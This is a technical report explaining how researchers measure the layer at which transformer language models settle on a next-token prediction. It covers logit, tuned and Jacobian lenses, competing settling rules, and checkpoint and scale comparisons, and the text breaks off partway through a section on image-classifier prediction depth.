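# How the Depth at Which Language Models Form Predictions Changes with Training and Scale

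## How a language model builds a prediction, layer by layer

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similarly structured layers, each processing the output of the one before it. Researchers can often identify the model's eventual answer from the output of a layer before the last. This report is about which layer the answer settles at, and whether that layer moves earlier or later as a model trains for longer or as developers build larger models. This matters for forecasting because scores on some tests stay flat for much of training, or across several model sizes, and then climb steeply. If the settling layer shifted before such a climb, measuring it would give forecasters some warning of an ability before it showed up in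 test scores.

### From text to a next-token distribution

A model first splits its input into tokens, the units of text it works with. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer ones need several. "Colosseum" takes four in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for looking inside models. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives vocabulary sizes from about 50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 to over 250,000 for the multilingual model BLOOM. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Every layer then alters the vector at each token position, and the vector at one position after a given layer is called the hidden state.

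Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions but not later ones. It compares a vector computed at the current position with vectors computed at this position and all earlier ones, then takes a weighted average in which better matches count for more. The feed-forward sublayer (also called an MLP) then works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, while feed-forward sublayers often transform features and retrieve facts.

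Neither sublayer overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there. Writing $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ for everything that layer contributes,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_L = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_L,$$

where $h_0$ is the vector from the lookup table and L the total number of layers. This running sum is the residual stream. (The formula leaves out a normalisation that rescales the vector before each sublayer.)

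After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The score of a token is the dot product of its row with the final hidden state, $z_v = w_v \cdot h_L$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 87, 12 and 1.6 per cent. A forward pass is one complete run from the tokens through all L layers to this distribution. It produces a distribution at every position in the text, but only the one at the last position is used to choose the next token.

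Because the residual stream is a sum, the contest between two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$ is a sum as well. Normalisation aside, the lead of $a$ over $b$ is

$$z_a - z_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (w_a - w_b)\cdot f_k .$$

Each layer adds a positive or negative amount to token $a$'s lead. Token $a$ may be behind for most of the layers and overtake at the end, or it may go ahead early and stay there. A prediction settles at the first layer after which the final top-ranked token stays ahead of every other token in the vocabulary.

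### Reading a middle layer

The simplest way to see a prediction develop is to apply the unembedding to the hidden state at an intermediate layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in 2020 and named the method the logit lens ("logit" is the usual term for a score before the softmax). Belrose and colleagues note that in GPT-2 the resulting distributions converge fairly steadily on the final one. They also point out that the true output depends on the hidden state at layer $\ell$ plus everything the remaining layers add, and that the logit lens sets those additions to zero.

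Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research, using Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model. One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes show up in the middle of the network, and typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Stopping the forward pass at one of those middle layers might therefore have given a different continuation and a different impression of how the network processed the pattern. The student remained unsure how to get from such a reading to a general trend in the model's behaviour. This is a fair worry, because a claim about where predictions settle needs averages over many thousands of tokens rather than a single prompt.

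A hidden state can also contain information that the top token in its reading doesn't show. In another example from the same paper, the reading at layer 20 over the word "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When the researchers copied that hidden state into the same layer of a second run, on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the output changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The later layers could therefore get "Paris" from a state whose top reading was "France".

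The plain lens also gives inaccurate readings for some families of models. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues largely fixes this with a learned correction for each layer, but the plain lens can still be preferable. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses it deliberately because the paper studies how close each layer's state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, and a lens that accounted for later processing would obscure this.

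The same paper summarises a 2024 investigation of several model families that divided the layers into four phases. In the first, called "detokenization", the network assembles token fragments into larger units. The second is "feature engineering", and in the third, features combine into candidate next tokens. In the last phase, the network suppresses irrelevant features, which sharpens the choice between candidates. If that picture is right, the token the model finally predicts should usually become the most probable candidate during the third phase, and later layers should mostly raise its probability further. The phase boundaries need not fall at the same layer for every token, let alone for every model.

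### Training steps and checkpoints

A model starts with random weights and improves in small steps. At each step it processes a batch of text, a program compares the predicted distribution at every position with the actual next token, and an optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. A researcher can run the same prompts through a series of checkpoints to see whether the settling layer moves.

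Outsiders can only do this if the developer published the saved copies, and many developers who release weights release only the finished model. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, was the first suite built for this purpose at this scale. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), on the same English text in the same order. They trained a second set of eight on a version of the text with near-duplicates removed. Each training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onward.

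The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops the OLMo models. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every intermediate checkpoint of a 7-billion and a 32-billion-parameter model, together with the training data. Pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as Pythia's. Researchers now often use OLMo together with Pythia. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses three sizes of OLMo-2, one of OLMo-3, three of Pythia and two models from the LLM360 project, with roughly twenty checkpoints from each. It leaves out the Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly.

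Pythia's models are also weak more generally. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) notes that even the largest scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Since no jump in MMLU scores occurs within the suite, researchers can't use it to study what precedes one. Olmicro is Ai2's attempt at a modern replacement, with five sizes from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 checkpoints. However, four fifths of its layers are recurrent, meaning that they carry a running summary along the text instead of looking back at each earlier position as attention layers do. Findings about the depth at which its predictions settle may therefore not carry over to an ordinary transformer.

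Comparing checkpoints with a lens also has a trap in it, because the unembedding is itself still learning. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, give the example of "The keys to the cabinet", where the grammatical continuation is "are". They took the final hidden state of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000. Under the unembedding from that same step, "is" scored higher. Under the unembedding from the end of training, "are" did, although the hidden state was exactly the same. Write $h$ and $w_v$ for the hidden state and the token's row at an earlier checkpoint, and $h'$ and $w'_v$ for the same two vectors at a later one. The token's score then changes by

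$$z'_v - z_v = w'_v \cdot (h' - h) + (w'_v - w_v) \cdot h.$$

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state and the second from the change in the unembedding. In the cabinet example, the hidden state stays fixed, so the first term is zero and the second accounts for the whole reversal. In an ordinary comparison of checkpoints, both terms contribute, and a researcher cannot separate them from the scores alone.

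The worry is greatest early in training. He and colleagues found that Pythia's unembedding reorganises itself between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training, when the public suite has very few checkpoints. By then a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, could already recover information that the model's outputs did not yet show. To test the cause, they trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. Faster learning in the unembedding closed the gap between probe and outputs sooner and barely affected the final loss, the standard measure of prediction error. This is good evidence that the timing of the unembedding's learning matters, at least in small models. An apparent shift in settling depth during the first one or two per cent of training therefore needs to be measured again with the unembedding held fixed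 before anyone treats it as a change in the layers.

### Three meanings of scale

People say that a model has been "scaled up" when it has more layers, when its layers are wider (the hidden state is a longer vector), or when it has trained on more data. For the question of depth these are different changes, and the usual label for a model, its parameter count, mixes the first two. The dimensions that Biderman and colleagues list for Pythia show how badly:

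| Pythia model | Layers | Width of hidden state | Parameters, without embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 19 million |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 85 million |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 302 million |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 806 million |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 1.2 billion |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 2.5 billion |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.4 billion |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 11.3 billion |

The 1B model has 16 layers, while the 410M model has 24. A prediction that settles at layer 12 has settled halfway through the 410M model but three quarters of the way through the 1B model. A plot of settling depth against parameter count will have a kink at 1B caused by the difference in layer count rather than by size.

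The parameter count in the last column is about 12Ld² for a model with L layers of width d, so it grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of the width. Some pairs of models in the table differ in depth or width but not both, which helps separate the effects of the two. From 1B to 1.4B, the width stays at 2,048 while the number of layers rises from 16 to 24. From 410M to 1.4B, the number of layers stays at 24 while the width doubles, which quadruples the parameter count. From 2.8B to 6.9B, the width also grows while the number of layers stays the same. The learning rate differs within each pair too, so these comparisons don't fully isolate depth or width, but they come closer than comparing all the models in order of size.

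The effects of model size and data are easier to separate in Pythia, because all eight sizes were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. But that is over 4,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest, so the larger models were trained on far less data relative to their size. In Olmicro, size and data vary together, with pretraining runs ranging from 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, so a difference between its smallest and largest models in the depth at which predictions form could come from either.

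### Steps inside a forward pass and outside it

The number of layers, unlike width or training data, limits how many operations the network can carry out one after another in a single forward pass. A hidden state at layer 10 can draw only on layer 9 states at the same or earlier positions, which can draw only on layer 8 states, and so on. A longer prompt gives each layer more input, and a wider layer does more computation in parallel, but neither adds sequential steps. If a problem seems to need more sequential steps than the layers allow, the network can solve it only by finding a shortcut that takes fewer.

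A model can get around the limit on how many layers act in sequence by writing text. Lincroft and colleagues explain that each run of the model produces one token, which the program appends to the input before running the model again. The last layer's result therefore feeds back into the first layer. A chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, deliberately uses this loop. With k tokens of reasoning, a model with L layers can apply up to (k + 1) × L layers in sequence before the answer's first token appears. A 24-layer model that writes a hundred tokens of reasoning can apply up to 2,424, although each run passes on the last layer's result only as a single chosen token.

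The "Think" versions of Olmo 3 are trained to reason in this way. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6 on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while OLMo 2 Instruct, an earlier model of the same nominal size, scored 4.6. Better data and training methods account for an unknown part of that difference. For models that reason in writing, much of the gain may come from the extra forward passes, which a measurement of where each token settles within its own pass would not count.

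## What prediction depth is and how it is measured

To measure where a prediction settles, a researcher has to choose a probe, which turns a middle layer's hidden state into a distribution over tokens, and a rule for when that distribution counts as settled. Published papers differ on both, and the same prediction can settle halfway through the network under one combination and near the end under another. Below, $p_\ell$ is the distribution the probe gives after layer $\ell$, and $p_L$ is the model's actual output.

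### Rules for when a prediction has settled

The simplest rule considers only the top-ranked token. Prediction depth is the layer after which that token no longer changes:

$$\min\{\ell : \operatorname{top}(p_k) = \operatorname{top}(p_L)\ \text{for every } k \ge \ell\}.$$

Belrose and colleagues adapted this definition from research on image classifiers. The condition covers every later layer, so if a token leads at layer 10, falls behind at layer 15 and leads again from layer 20 onward, the depth is 20. Depth does not depend on confidence, so a token that leads with 6 per cent probability counts as settled, just like one that leads with 95 per cent. Wrong predictions also have a depth, because the comparison is with the model's own output and not with the correct answer.

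Other rules compare whole distributions, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution $p$ and a second distribution $q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log_2 \frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Suppose the final output gives two tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, while a middle layer gives them 50 per cent each. The divergence is then 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.74 bits, so the result depends on which one is the reference.

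Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned this into a depth by taking the layer where the divergence from the final output drops below half its largest value at any layer:

$$\min\{\ell : D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,p_\ell) < \tfrac{1}{2}\max_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,p_k)\}.$$

They also used a cruder comparison. Write $T_5(p)$ for the five most probable tokens under $p$. Their overlap measure gives the layer at which the share of common tokens first exceeds 0.3:

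$$\min\{\ell : |T_5(p_\ell) \cap T_5(p_L)|\,/\,5 > 0.3\}.$$

At a single position, the share can only be a multiple of 0.2, so two tokens in common are enough. Their order doesn't matter, and the token the model finally predicts need not be one of them.

The last of their measures needs no probe at all. It compares what a layer adds, $f_\ell$, with the hidden state that the layer received, $h_{\ell-1}$, using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

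$$\cos(f_\ell, h_{\ell-1}) = \frac{f_\ell \cdot h_{\ell-1}}{\|f_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell-1}\|}.$$

A cosine near zero suggests that the layer is writing in a direction the residual stream did not yet contain. A negative value means that the layer is partly erasing what is there, and a positive value means that it is strengthening it. Hu and colleagues average the cosine over whole layers and over the attention and feed-forward sublayers. In the models they examined, it starts out positive, falls below zero for much of the first half of the network and then turns positive again. They define the effective depth as this last change of sign, where the network switches from building new content to refining its output. This differs from measuring when the answer settled, because a layer can strengthen the content of the residual stream while two candidate tokens are still changing rank order.

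A further variant replaces KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is the same in either order, and *Beyond Entropy* (2026) gives its maximum as log 2, which is 1 bit or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines the settling depth as the first layer at which this divergence from the final output is no greater than a threshold of 0.5. Comparing models at this threshold also requires using the same unit, because 0.5 is half the possible range in bits but 72 per cent of it in nats. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a separate threshold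 for each architecture. That may be sensible within one model, but it makes a difference in depth between two architectures hard to interpret.

Chen and colleagues apply their threshold to the lowest divergence reached so far, to make the definition strict. This does not change the measured depth, because the running minimum first reaches the threshold at the same layer as the divergence itself. Their rule therefore records the first crossing, so a prediction that comes close to the final output at layer 10 and moves away again at layer 12 still has a settling depth of 10. The top-token rule would instead give the later layer at which the prediction returns.

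### One forward pass, several depths

In an invented example that illustrates the differences, an eight-layer model completes "The capital of Australia is". For simplicity, each city name is a single token.

| Layer | Top token | KL from final output (bits) | Jensen–Shannon (bits) | Shared top-5 tokens | Cosine of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 8.5 | 0.98 | 0 | +0.08 |
| 2 | the | 8.1 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.03 |
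| 3 | a | 7.4 | 0.96 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 4 | located | 5.2 | 0.88 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 5 | Canberra | 2.8 | 0.66 | 1 | +0.05 |
| 6 | Sydney | 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | +0.07 |
| 7 | Canberra | 0.1 | 0.04 | 4 | +0.09 |
| 8 | Canberra | 0 | 0 | 5 | +0.12 |

The cosine turns from negative to positive at layer 4. KL peaks at 8.5 bits and falls below half of that, 4.25, at layer 5. The top-5 overlap first exceeds 0.3 at layer 6, with two shared tokens. The top token settles only at layer 7, after "Sydney" overtakes "Canberra" for one layer. The Jensen–Shannon rule gives layer 6 if the threshold of 0.5 is in bits, and layer 5 if it is in nats. So this one prediction settles anywhere from halfway to seven eighths of the way through the model, depending on the measure.

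A weakness of the half-maximum rule is that a worse probe can change the measured depth even when the model stays the same. If a worse probe had produced a divergence of 12 bits at layer 1 in the table and left the other rows unchanged, half the maximum would be 6 bits, and the depth would move from layer 5 to layer 4. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens measures are somewhat unstable, and their rules give different depths on real models too.

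Papers also differ in what they average. Belrose and colleagues compute a depth for every example, while Hu and colleagues report one depth for each model and dataset. If predictions settled at layer 10 for half the tokens and at layer 30 for the other half, an average of 20 would describe none of them, and a change in the mix of tokens could be mistaken for a change in the network.

### Counting from the start or from the end

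A depth can be an absolute layer number, a relative depth (the layer number divided by L) or a distance from the end (the number of layers left after the prediction settles). The choice usually matters little within one model, but when models have different numbers of layers, a trend can appear under one measure and not under another.

Suppose predictions settle, on average, six layers before the end of both a 28-layer model and a 64-layer model. They settle at layer 22 in the first and layer 58 in the second, so relative depth rises from 22/28, or 0.79, to 58/64, or 0.91. A paper that measures relative depth could report that predictions settle later in the larger model, while one that measures distance from the end could report no change. The table starts from the 28-layer model and gives the values for the 64-layer model if each quantity in turn stayed constant.

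| What stays constant | Settling layer, out of 64 | Relative depth | Layers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute layer | 22 | 0.34 | 42 |
| Relative depth | about 50 | 0.79 | about 14 |
| Distance from the end | 58 | 0.91 | 6 |

The rows correspond to different ideas about what extra layers do. A constant relative depth would fit a network that spreads the same stages over more layers. A constant distance from the end would fit a network that needs a fixed number of layers to finalize its output and uses all the additional ones to build the prediction. If the absolute layer stayed constant, the extra layers would only refine a prediction the network had already formed.

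Cut-offs based on relative depth have the same ambiguity. Chen and colleagues call a token "deep-thinking" if it settles at or beyond 85 per cent of the layers, rounded up, which is layer 24 in a 28-layer model and layer 55 in a 64-layer model. A token that settles six layers before the end therefore counts as deep-thinking in the larger model but not in the smaller one.

Papers also number layers differently. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) counts from zero and divides by L − 1, so the first layer has relative depth 0 and the last has 1. Hu and colleagues also count from zero but add one before dividing by L, which agrees with the convention here. Layer 22 of 28 has relative depth 0.78 under the first method and 0.79 under the second. The difference is harmless for most purposes, but it is worth checking which method a paper uses before interpreting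 a shift of a hundredth or two.

### What the logit lens gets wrong

All of these measures except the cosine depend on the probe. The logit lens has no trained parts, and it works poorly on several models other than GPT-2. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers, Belrose and colleagues show an example in which the lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token is often the input token in more than half the layers. A depth computed from such readings would be late no matter when the network formed its prediction, because the final token cannot consistently rank first in layers where the lens mostly returns the input.

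The readings can be biased even where they look plausible. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token in the vocabulary over a large body of text, and compared the averages from the lens at a given layer with those from the final output. An unbiased lens would give the same averages, even if it were often wrong about individual tokens. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets of averages was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure for the outputs of Pythia 160M relative to those of Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits. The lens systematically favoured some tokens over others until the very end of the network. Anyone who knew the bias could have predicted which way the readings would move, so their movement cannot simply reflect the model taking in more evidence.

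One cause is that later layers may add a nonzero average to the hidden state. The network can come to rely on this constant shift, which the logit lens leaves out. Another cause is representational drift, in which the same feature may sit in different directions of the hidden state at different layers. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of the hidden state (how its coordinates vary together) at each pair of layers in Pythia 12B. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominate the raw comparison. With those removed, similarity falls smoothly as layers get further apart. The covariance also often changes sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the unembedding uses.

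The choice of lens can reverse conclusions about what early layers are doing. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the top-ranked early predictions are mostly very common tokens under the tuned lens, but under the logit lens most are outside the thousand most frequent tokens. The paper attributes the logit lens result to that lens failing to decode early layers. Tens of thousands of tokens are outside the top thousand, so roughly random predictions would mostly come from that group.

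### The tuned lens

The tuned lens repairs the logit lens with a small trained correction at each layer, while the model's own weights stay frozen. The correction has two parts, which answer the two problems above. A vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the remaining layers add on average. A matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the coordinates in use at layer $\ell$ to those that the unembedding expects. Together they form an affine map, meaning a linear transformation plus a constant. The corrected state then goes through the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

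$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix. For each batch of text, the program runs the frozen model, takes the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and the final distribution $p_L$, and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_L\,\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\right].$$

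The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the token that actually comes next in the text. Training therefore does not reward the lens for learning things about language that the model has not learned, and a perfect lens would reproduce the model's errors.

The procedure takes little compute. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, some 65 million tokens in total, and could train a full set of corrections in under an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. Much of the saving comes from reusing the unembedding. For Pythia 12B, each layer's matrix has 26 million entries, while a new unembedding would have about ten times as many. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) applied the same procedure, with the same number of steps and tokens, to 8- and 9-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 families.

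A lens can often still work after the model it was trained on is trained further. Belrose and colleagues took a lens trained on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, using Vicuna's unembedding. On ordinary web text, the divergence from the model's output was at worst 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on chat data they found no significant difference. This supports using the same lens to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. It is much weaker evidence for reusing a lens across checkpoints from early pretraining, when the hidden states and the unembedding are both still changing quickly.

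The tuned lens did well on the problems it was designed to address. It was much less biased than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B and made better predictions at every layer across the Pythia models. It also gave usable readings for BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

Belrose and colleagues tested by intervention whether the lens responds to the same features that the model uses, which low error alone would not show. They searched for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the lens. They erased each direction by setting the hidden state's component along it to its average value over the data. They measured the direction's influence as the KL divergence between outputs before and after the erasure, once for the lens and once for the rest of the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two rankings of influence had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. No direction had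 a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

A second test, on Pythia 160M, checked whether changing important directions shifts the lens reading and the final output in the same way. The researchers replaced the values of the ten most important directions at one position with those from an unrelated text, then compared the two shifts. Agreement increased towards the later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Both models are small by current standards, so this is good evidence about the method but weak evidence about any particular large model.

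### Whether the model uses an answer that a lens can read

Being able to read an answer from a model's hidden state does not show that the model uses it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, notes that its logit-lens results show that a hidden state lines up with a task value, but not that later computation depends on it. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for probes in general, and treat interventions as the way to test whether the model uses the information.

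In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) describes a single neuron in GPT-2 Small's final feed-forward sublayer whose activity reliably indicates which of two processing patterns the sublayer is in. Setting that neuron to zero changes the model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by less than 0.1 per cent. Balogh compares the neuron to a vote counter, whose removal does not change the election. The top token in a lens reading could likewise reflect the model's processing but have little effect on its output. Researchers can test this by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes, as Lincroft and colleagues did when they turned "Rome" into "Paris".

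Later layers sometimes discard a better answer than the one the model outputs, so an answer that is readable at an early layer may not be used. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models classification tasks with deliberately wrong worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy measured with the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance at the output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens on character-counting tasks to locate the layers that suppress a correct count encoded earlier. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), models predict sequences from an artificial random process with known probabilities. Tuned-lens readings at early to middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the final output was. The lens had never seen those probabilities in training, so the information must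 have come from the model. The paper suggests that patterns learned in pretraining may dominate in the later layers.

In cases like these, prediction depth gives the layer at which the final, worse answer formed, not the layer at which the network first had a good one. This matters for anyone hoping to spot an ability before it appears in test scores, because the measure may miss a layer where the ability is already present.

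### Whether the curve shows a guess under revision

Lens accuracy usually rises with depth, but this doesn't show that the network forms a guess early on and then revises it layer by layer, because any layered classifier would produce a rising curve. For example, the layers in an image network might detect edges, then curves, then circles, then eyes, then faces. If a separate linear classifier were trained on each layer, the later ones would recognise people better because eyes are more informative than edges. That wouldn't mean the edge detectors contained a provisional guess about a face. A tuned lens also has a separately trained map at each layer, so its accuracy could rise for the same reason.

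Stronger evidence would come from using one lens at many layers, since that can only work if the prediction has a common format throughout. Belrose and colleagues tried this on Pythia 12B. Lenses transferred to nearby layers with a small loss of accuracy, and the loss tended to grow with distance. The loss also tended to be smaller between layers with more similar covariances (a Spearman correlation of −0.78). This suggests that nearby layers share a format that gradually changes with depth, but nearby layers would be similar in any case because each layer adds to a running sum.

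Their other evidence bears more directly on revision. In Pythia 6.9B, they compared what each layer adds with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which prediction error rises fastest. At every layer, the addition pointed against the gradient at least 95 per cent of the time. The cosines were small, never exceeding 0.05 in size, but random vectors of the same length would almost never reach even a fiftieth of that. Deleting any single layer other than the first also did very little damage. We would expect these results if each layer nudged the hidden state towards a better prediction. If every layer strictly needed the output of the one before it, deleting a layer would do more damage.

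The plain logit lens is also relevant because it is the same at every layer. Balogh reports that in GPT-2 Small it shows the same three phases as the tuned lens. The share of correct top tokens rises by 1 to 2 percentage points per layer at first, then by 5 to 6 per layer at layers 7 to 9 (numbered from 0 to 11), before a final phase. So in this model at least, something like a readable guess improves from layer to layer, but much of the improvement happens in those three layers.

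### When the lens runs ahead of the network

The tuned lens can also err in the opposite direction, by finding an answer before the network has put it into a form its later layers can use. The clearest evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study mainly of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper compares the logit and tuned lenses with its own method, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained matrix with the average effect that small changes at a layer have on the final hidden state, at the same position and at later ones.

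One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts requires the model to arrive at "Mars" before it can answer "red". With layers numbered from 0 (first) to 100 (last), the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only in the upper layers. Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the tuned lens was the worst of the three at recovering that step. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens uses early signals to infer what kind of token the answer will be, then outputs the most likely token of that kind. If they are right, a prediction depth of 38 for "red" would mark the layer at which a trained map can guess the answer, and the network might still be computing which planet the question is about.

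In roughly the first third of the network, they found that the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity and that nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$. A constant is the same for every input, so the accuracy of those early readings came from a default guess about common tokens. This can distort depth measurements. If the default guess at layer 1 is "the" and the model's final prediction is also "the", the top token may never change, and the measured depth will be 1. Common words would then seem to settle very early, whether or not the network had done anything to predict them.

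The Jacobian lens is a poor tool for measuring the depth at which a model forms its prediction, because it agreed least of the three lenses with the model's next-token distribution through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this low agreement as useful for studying intermediate thoughts. The lens also may not work on small models. A LessWrong post, *J lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, reports that even the lens's best configuration ranked the target tokens roughly a hundred times lower than the logit lens did.

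The two remaining ways to measure depth, the logit lens and the tuned lens, tend to err in opposite directions. The logit lens can detect an answer too late, because it may miss the answer until the network has moved it into the output coordinates. The tuned lens can report an answer as soon as an affine map can extract it, which may be too early. If both lenses show a shift of similar size between two models or two checkpoints, the shift is unlikely to come from the probe. If only the tuned lens shows a shift, a control that keeps its bias $b_\ell$ and discards the hidden state would show how much of the shift was a change in the lens's default guess.

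## Why some predictions settle later than others

Within one trained model, some predictions settle after a few layers and others only at the last layer. There is good evidence that harder predictions take more layers, where "harder" means that the example is more unusual or the word is more difficult to guess. Researchers disagree about whether this also holds for problems that take many steps of reasoning.

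### Early-settling images

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth as a measure of how difficult an image is for a network. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose representations were closest to that of the image and let them vote on its label. An image's prediction depth is the layer after which the vote no longer changes. They chose this method over training a linear classifier on each layer because, in the network they tried, such a classifier could already separate the whole training set by label after the first convolution. Using one would have left almost no differences in depth to study.

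They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and a plain network with seven hidden layers on four datasets of small images. For each of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, they trained 250 models, holding out a different random tenth of the data each time, so each image was in the training set for some models and new to others. In ResNet18, average depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and highest for CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes. If the prediction for an image settled late in one model, it tended to settle late in others, including models with a different architecture.

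Held-out images whose predictions settled early were more likely to be classified correctly, but depth is more directly related to whether models agree than to whether they are right. Baldock and colleagues measured the share of models that made the most common prediction for each image. The lowest share observed at each average depth fell roughly linearly as depth rose, whether or not the common prediction was correct. For example, the prediction for a photo of a bird against a blue sky could settle early on "aeroplane" in almost every model.

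Images whose predictions settled in earlier layers were also learned earlier in training. The paper measures when an image was learned by its iteration learned, the training step after which the model's answer no longer changes. Prediction depth applies the same rule to layers. The researchers found the same parallel when they gave 40 per cent of CIFAR10's training images random labels. During training, the network at first classified many of these images by their original labels and only later memorised the random ones. In the finished network, the neighbour votes followed the same order, from the original labels in the early layers to the random labels in the late ones.

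Images whose predictions settled early also had wider margins. The output margin is the gap between the two highest class scores, and the input margin is the smallest change to the image that would alter the predicted class. For VGG16 on CIFAR10, the depth at which predictions settled had a correlation of −0.70 with the output margin and −0.69 with the input margin.

To test the link with margins, the researchers tried to train a network with very small ones. For an image with correct class $i$ and class scores $z$, they used a zero-margin hinge loss,

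$$\sum_{j \ne i} \max(0,\; z_j - z_i),$$

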